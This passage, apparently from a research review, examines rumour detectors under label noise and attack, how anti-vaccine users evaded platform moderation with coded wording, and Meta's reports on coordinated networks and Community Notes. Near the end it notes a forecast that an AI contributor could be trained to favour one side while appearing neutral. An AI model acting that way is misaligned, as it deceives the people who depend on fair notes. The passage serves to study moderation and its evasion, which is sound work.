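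All of these findings come from theorems or experiments on images. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues ran the experiment needed for direct evidence on rumours. Researchers would need to check the labels carefully, reverse 0, 5 and 10 per cent of the training labels, and train detectors with and without an attacker. Comparing the detectors' accuracy on clean and attacked posts with correct labels would show whether adversarial training makes label errors more or less harmful.

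### Possible remedies

Changing the loss function can limit the effect of wrong labels. Let $p$ be the probability the detector gives the recorded label. The gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, with respect to the detector's raw score has size $1 - p$, which is 0.95 for an example with $p = 0.05$. With the loss $1 - p$, the gradient has size $p(1-p)$, or about 0.05, so the same example has little effect on training. This helps if the label is wrong, but a correctly labelled post also has a low $p$ after a successful attack, and those posts matter most for adversarial training. The loss alone cannot distinguish the two cases, though comparing $p$ before and after the attack might, since a mislabelled post will often have a low $p$ from the start.

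Data augmentation can make a detector less sensitive to small changes by adding extra versions of a post, but it has a similar limit because each version normally inherits the original label, even when that label is wrong. *Rumor Detection with Adaptive Data Augmentation and Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, combines augmentation with adversarial training in a detector meant to withstand both noise and attacks.

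Unlabelled posts avoid this problem if training requires only that a post and its altered version get the same verdict. Rice and colleagues found that only adding semi-supervised data could improve on early stopping, although its results varied widely from one point in training to the next. Rumour researchers have many more unlabelled conversations than labelled ones. *Towards Real-World Rumor Detection* (2025) describes a move towards methods that use them, including anomaly detection, which looks for posts that spread unusually, and positive-unlabelled learning, which starts from known rumours and a large mixed collection. Its own detector, AD-GSCL, is designed for the realistic case in which rumours are a small minority. These methods need fewer labels, but training for consistency does not ensure accuracy, because a detector that wrongly accepts a rumour can learn to accept every version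 of it.

Designed features can reduce how much a detector has to learn from labels. *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection* argues that a GCN has trouble learning an account's influence across the whole network because it combines information only from nearby nodes. A designer could supply a measure of that influence directly, or choose features that are hard to fake, such as an account's record over several years. The rounding layer for MNIST similarly built in knowledge of the data that the network would otherwise have had to learn. The advantage disappears if an attacker can easily change the feature, and attackers can hire accounts with long records.

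Edge filtering gives suspicious links less weight. The filter that Song and colleagues tested against false replies learns how to weight links from the same labels as the rest of the detector, so errors in those labels can also make the filter less accurate. An attacker who can query the detector could also look for links that the filter does not down-weight. SINCon, the 2025 defence for reply trees, does not need to identify suspicious links.

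Robust aggregation limits the influence of new neighbours, whatever the labels. If a detector takes the median of the sharers' scores instead of the mean, a post with 100 suspicious sharers keeps a high score until the attacker adds about 100 trustworthy ones. The protection is weak for a new post with four sharers, and the median can discard useful evidence, such as one sharer with a long record of hoaxes. GAFSI's budget also lets the attacker add as many accounts as have already shared the post, which can be enough to make a median break down.

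## Evasion of moderation on live platforms

Researchers find evasion hard to measure on live platforms because they can't see the detector's verdict on a post, which they could look up in a laboratory experiment. Outsiders see only whether the post is still up and how people have reacted to it. People trying to evade moderation have to learn from the same limited evidence.

### Coded posts about vaccines

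During the COVID-19 pandemic, a team at the University of Washington followed accounts on Instagram, Facebook and Twitter that opposed vaccination. Two of its members, Rachel Moran and Joseph Schafer, described how users avoided moderation in an interview with Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities. Users misspelled sensitive words, replaced them with symbols or unrelated everyday words, posted text as images, and led readers to blocked sites indirectly. One user told followers that the posts about groceries were meant to avoid moderation.

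Damilola Ayeni, a doctoral student in Australia, interviewed anti-vaccine activists on Facebook. According to The Conversation's *How are social media platforms managing vaccine misinformation*, she found that their groups had begun to moderate themselves. Members shared rules based on what they expected filters and fact-checkers to look for. One activist reported deleting other members' obviously untrue posts, so some false claims were removed because of the threat of moderation, even though no filter had flagged them. Some administrators left risky posts up briefly so that members could see them before Facebook acted.

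Neither project measured how often the tactics worked. Moran said there was no definitive evidence either way, but inferred some effect because the posts and communities were still online. However, anyone who studies only visible posts misses those that filters removed. Steinberg (2021), a reporter for PolitiFact, found that platforms had caught some coded posts and missed others. Measuring evasion would require comparing similar posts with and without the coded wording, and none of these observers did that.

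Users still had firm beliefs about the filters, which Moran calls "folk theories". Media Matters, an American campaign group, found Instagram users claiming that a pro-vaccine sticker made their posts more visible. Such beliefs can last even if they are wrong. Suppose a filter removes one post in ten, whether or not the wording is coded. A user who posts five coded messages has a 59 per cent chance ($0.9^5$) of seeing all five stay up, and may well conclude that the code worked. The simulated attackers also learned from noisy rewards, but they had many more attempts and could see the detector's real output.

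Reach is just as hard to interpret. Users often suspect a "shadow ban", in which a platform hides their posts without telling them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) tested for this with hourly data on three contested topics. A conventional analysis appeared to show highly statistically significant suppression. After correcting for size, language and the level at which it defined political stance, the study found no evidence of moderate or large suppression. Since even hourly data can mislead researchers, a user watching a few posts has little chance of working out what the platform is doing.

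### Getting past a filter and reaching people

A post that escapes a filter has not necessarily reached anyone. Suppose $N$ people would see a post if the platform left it alone, $s$ is the chance that it survives moderation, and $c$ is the share of viewers who understand it. If removal happens before anyone sees the post, the expected number of people who get the message is

$$N \times s \times c.$$

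With $N = 10{,}000$, $s = 0.6$ and $c = 0.95$, a plain version of the water post gets its message to 5,700 people on average. A coded version might survive 90 per cent of the time but make sense to only half its viewers, which would lower the average to 4,500.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) measured the trade-off between evading detection and being understood, using 700 examples of English COVID-19 misinformation coded to five different degrees. As the coding became heavier, seven language models detected less of the misinformation but also understood the coded terms less well. The study had no human readers, and members of a group may understand its codes much better than a model does. Outsiders may not understand them, which would limit a coded post's audience. The Virality Project's *Memes, Magnets, and Microchips* (2022), a study of vaccine misinformation by several research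 institutions, found that engagement came mainly from posts that spread beyond the community where they started.

Coded wording has uses besides evasion. Moran noted that it makes members feel part of an in-group. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* describes people using it to resist moderation they consider unjust, so a detector trained to treat coded wording as suspicious would also flag some of these people.

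Better evidence on reach comes from Twitter. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccine-sceptical communities produced about 25 per cent of the tweets in its sample before Twitter introduced its moderation policies and about 60 per cent by the end of 2022. Their tweets also spread more easily, from roughly one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. Moderation did not stop these communities from gaining reach, but the figures don't show that they evaded a classifier. Twitter may have seen many of the posts and allowed them, and other users may have lost interest in the subject.

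### A Polish network beside the simulated accounts

Coordinated campaigns are better documented than individual evasion, but mostly by the platforms that remove them. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 describes a network run from Poland that targeted Polish politics. The table compares this network with the 2023 PolitiFact experiment by Wang and colleagues.

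| | Simulated attack | Polish network |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 170 (bots, cyborgs and crowd workers) | 55 on Facebook and 1 on Instagram |
| Identities | Real users, chosen for their sharing history | Invented people with left-wing, right-wing or historical interests |
| Pages and groups | None | 36 Pages and 23 Groups |
| Activity | Up to 350 added shares | Joined civic groups and amplified political messages, without paid advertising |
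| Aim | Change a detector's verdict on 62 posts | Influence local political conversations |
| Audience | Not modelled | About 49,000 followers of the Pages, 1,100 of the Groups and 2,900 on Instagram |

The Polish network and the simulated attack both used a modest number of accounts with believable identities. But the Polish accounts apparently built those identities to win the trust of people in the groups they joined, while the simulated accounts needed histories that a GNN would score highly. The Polish network also ran its own Pages and Groups, so it could gather an audience instead of only adding shares to existing posts. Meta's report doesn't give the number of shares per post, so the sharing pattern can't be compared with the simulated one.

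The network's messages criticised the mayor of Warsaw and the Polish government and favoured the Law and Justice party. Some may have been false, but Meta did not need to decide that, because it removes such networks for their behaviour rather than their content. Removing the accounts also removes their posts. Links between accounts therefore help the attacker but also create a risk, because one investigation can end the whole campaign. None of the simulated attackers could lose accounts this way.

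This is Meta's own account, and parts of it are hard to reconcile. Meta says in its summary that it removed the campaigns before they could build authentic audiences, yet the Polish Pages had about 49,000 followers. Some of those may have been fake, but the network's 55 Facebook accounts could make up only a tiny fraction of them. Meta left the views column blank, so the campaign's reach is unknown. A second network, from Belarus, spent about $1,800 on advertising and attracted only about 200 followers to its Facebook Pages, which suggests that getting posts onto a platform is easier than attracting followers.

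### The automated signals Meta describes

In March 2026 the European Commission's notice *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) announced new reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and others, the first since the code became part of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Facebook and Instagram now face annual audits of their commitments, according to *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026). Companies' own accounts of their work need such checks. *Accountability in name only* (2026), which drew on a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, concluded that the platforms' claims about fighting disinformation did not match reality.

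Meta describes several kinds of automated signal:

- **New accounts.** Its systems look for accounts created in bulk from one location, suspicious email addresses and behaviour seen in earlier fake accounts.
- **Removed networks.** After a takedown, Meta adds data about the network to its detection systems to stop the operators from returning.
- **Copies of checked posts.** Once a fact-checker has rated a post false or misleading, software finds identical and nearly identical posts and labels them too.
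- **Repeat offenders.** Meta reduces the reach of accounts that repeatedly share content rated false.

These descriptions do not specify a GNN or any other type of model, so they are not evidence that Meta uses the designs attacked in the papers. They do not rule it out either, since a company has good reason to keep such details secret.

Unlike the detectors in the earlier sections, the label system starts with a person's verdict on a claim and then looks for copies, so an attacker has to make a post look different from the checked one instead of making it look true. Čejková observes in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* that flagged content often returns in a slightly altered form, but her essay does not count how often this happens.

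Meta's penalty for repeat offenders resembles a user-post graph in that an account's past affects what happens to its later posts. In the indirect attacks of 2023, accounts repaired their records by sharing real news. That would not work against Meta's penalty if the company counts false shares instead of calculating a proportion, as its wording suggests.

### Fact-checkers and community notes

Meta still pays outside fact-checkers in the EU. In the second half of 2025, it put their labels on more than 17 million items that people viewed on Facebook in the European Economic Area, and on more than 280,000 on Instagram. In the United States, it has replaced the fact-checkers with Community Notes, which some users write and others rate. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

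Meta's Community Notes were rare at first. In *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, Mündges (2026) argues for professional fact-checking and contrasts about 900 notes in the first six months with some 35 million labelled Facebook posts in the EU over a similar period. The comparison is uneven because software can copy one fact-check onto many posts. The programme has since grown. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) reports that Meta claimed more than 50,000 notes in total by September 2026, and that more than 200 million people in the United States saw one in July.

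Community Notes coverage still seems low. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes appeared on only 3 per cent of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. That website's list may not be typical, but if the figure is even roughly right, most people who post false claims on Instagram do not need to evade the notes.

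Community Notes are also a poor record of what is false. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes from the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many notes gave opinions or unnecessary context. Using them as training labels would add to the label noise already in rumour datasets.

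A note also has less effect than a fact-checker's label did. Meta told its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation policies, that a note does not penalise the author or reduce the post's reach. An attacker who wants an audience could therefore still succeed if readers ignore the note.

Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026. It plans to phase out fact-checkers there if the tests succeed, according to Interia's *Nowy plan Mety wywołał oburzenie ekspertów. Użytkownicy ocenią, co jest prawdą*. For now, the fact-checkers remain and ordinary users cannot see the notes.

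### What helps the defender and the attacker

An attacker on a live platform gets far less feedback than most simulated attackers. The platform does not publish a suspicion score, and it can limit how often an account posts, which seriously hinders attacks like BERT-ATTACK that need many queries. An attacker can train a surrogate model on public shares and replies, but cannot collect private signals such as the sign-up data Meta uses to find fake accounts. The surrogate also goes out of date whenever the platform retrains its systems.

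Account checks make coordination harder. Meta reports acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, and blocks most of those it removes within minutes of their creation. If such checks stopped 99 of every 100 new accounts, an attacker who wanted 170 would have to try to create 17,000. But Meta estimates that fake accounts still made up 4 to 5 per cent of daily active users, and these figures give little information about real people who are paid to share posts.

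Human reviewers can recognise sarcasm or an odd pattern of behaviour that a classifier misses, but they can check only a small part of what people post. Many of the datasets in the earlier experiments contain similar numbers of true and false items, but real feeds probably contain far more true ones. Suppose 1 per cent of a million posts are false and a detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of each kind. It will flag 9,000 false posts and 99,000 true ones, so only about 8 per cent of its warnings will be correct.

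A platform could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but that makes evasion easier. If it acted only on scores above 0.95, a false post scoring 0.97 would need only a small change to fall below the threshold. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), mistaken removals affect less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of items people post each quarter. That upper limit equals at least 100 million items a quarter, and it is not enough to calculate what share of removals are mistakes.

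Delay usually helps the attacker. Two studies found average waits of 26 and 65.7 hours for a Community Note on X, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. By then, most misleading posts have passed their peak. Meta can use delay against attackers in advertising, because it reviews each advertisement before publication and holds it for 24 hours. Holding ordinary posts in the same way would stop people from discussing news as it happens.

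A detector needs examples in each language, and a notes system needs enough contributors who understand both the language and the local disputes. The Oversight Board warned that the notes algorithm might divide contributors into two groups by whatever best explains their ratings, such as which football player they support, even if that has little to do with the country's political divisions. Agreement between the groups would then be weak evidence that a note is fair.

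### AI in coordinated networks

Language models make it cheaper to produce posts in many languages, and Meta has already found campaigns using AI. Its March 2026 reports describe a Pakistani network that used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and make realistic videos. A Russian network aimed at sub-Saharan Africa passed off AI-generated material as grassroots news. An Iranian network divided its accounts into "creators", such as fake political scientists, and "amplifiers" that spread their posts. The Iranian network resembles the coordinated roles in the 2023 experiment more closely than the Polish network does, but Meta does not mention it using AI.

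People may have been directing the accounts in all these cases. Meta describes AI producing material and helping to plan, not running a group of accounts by itself. It does not report how much AI helped any of the networks escape detection or gain followers.

In March 2026, the Oversight Board predicted that AI would make it easier to create and run networks of accounts that manipulate Community Notes, and that someone could train an AI contributor to favour one side while appearing neutral. These are forecasts, but research on X's version has already found that if 5 to 20 per cent of raters acted in bad faith, they could suppress helpful notes they targeted. AI could make such raters cheaper to supply. In Latin America, Meta requires contributors to have an account at least six months old with no violations, and a verified phone number or two-step login, which would slow down an operator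 who had not prepared accounts in advance.
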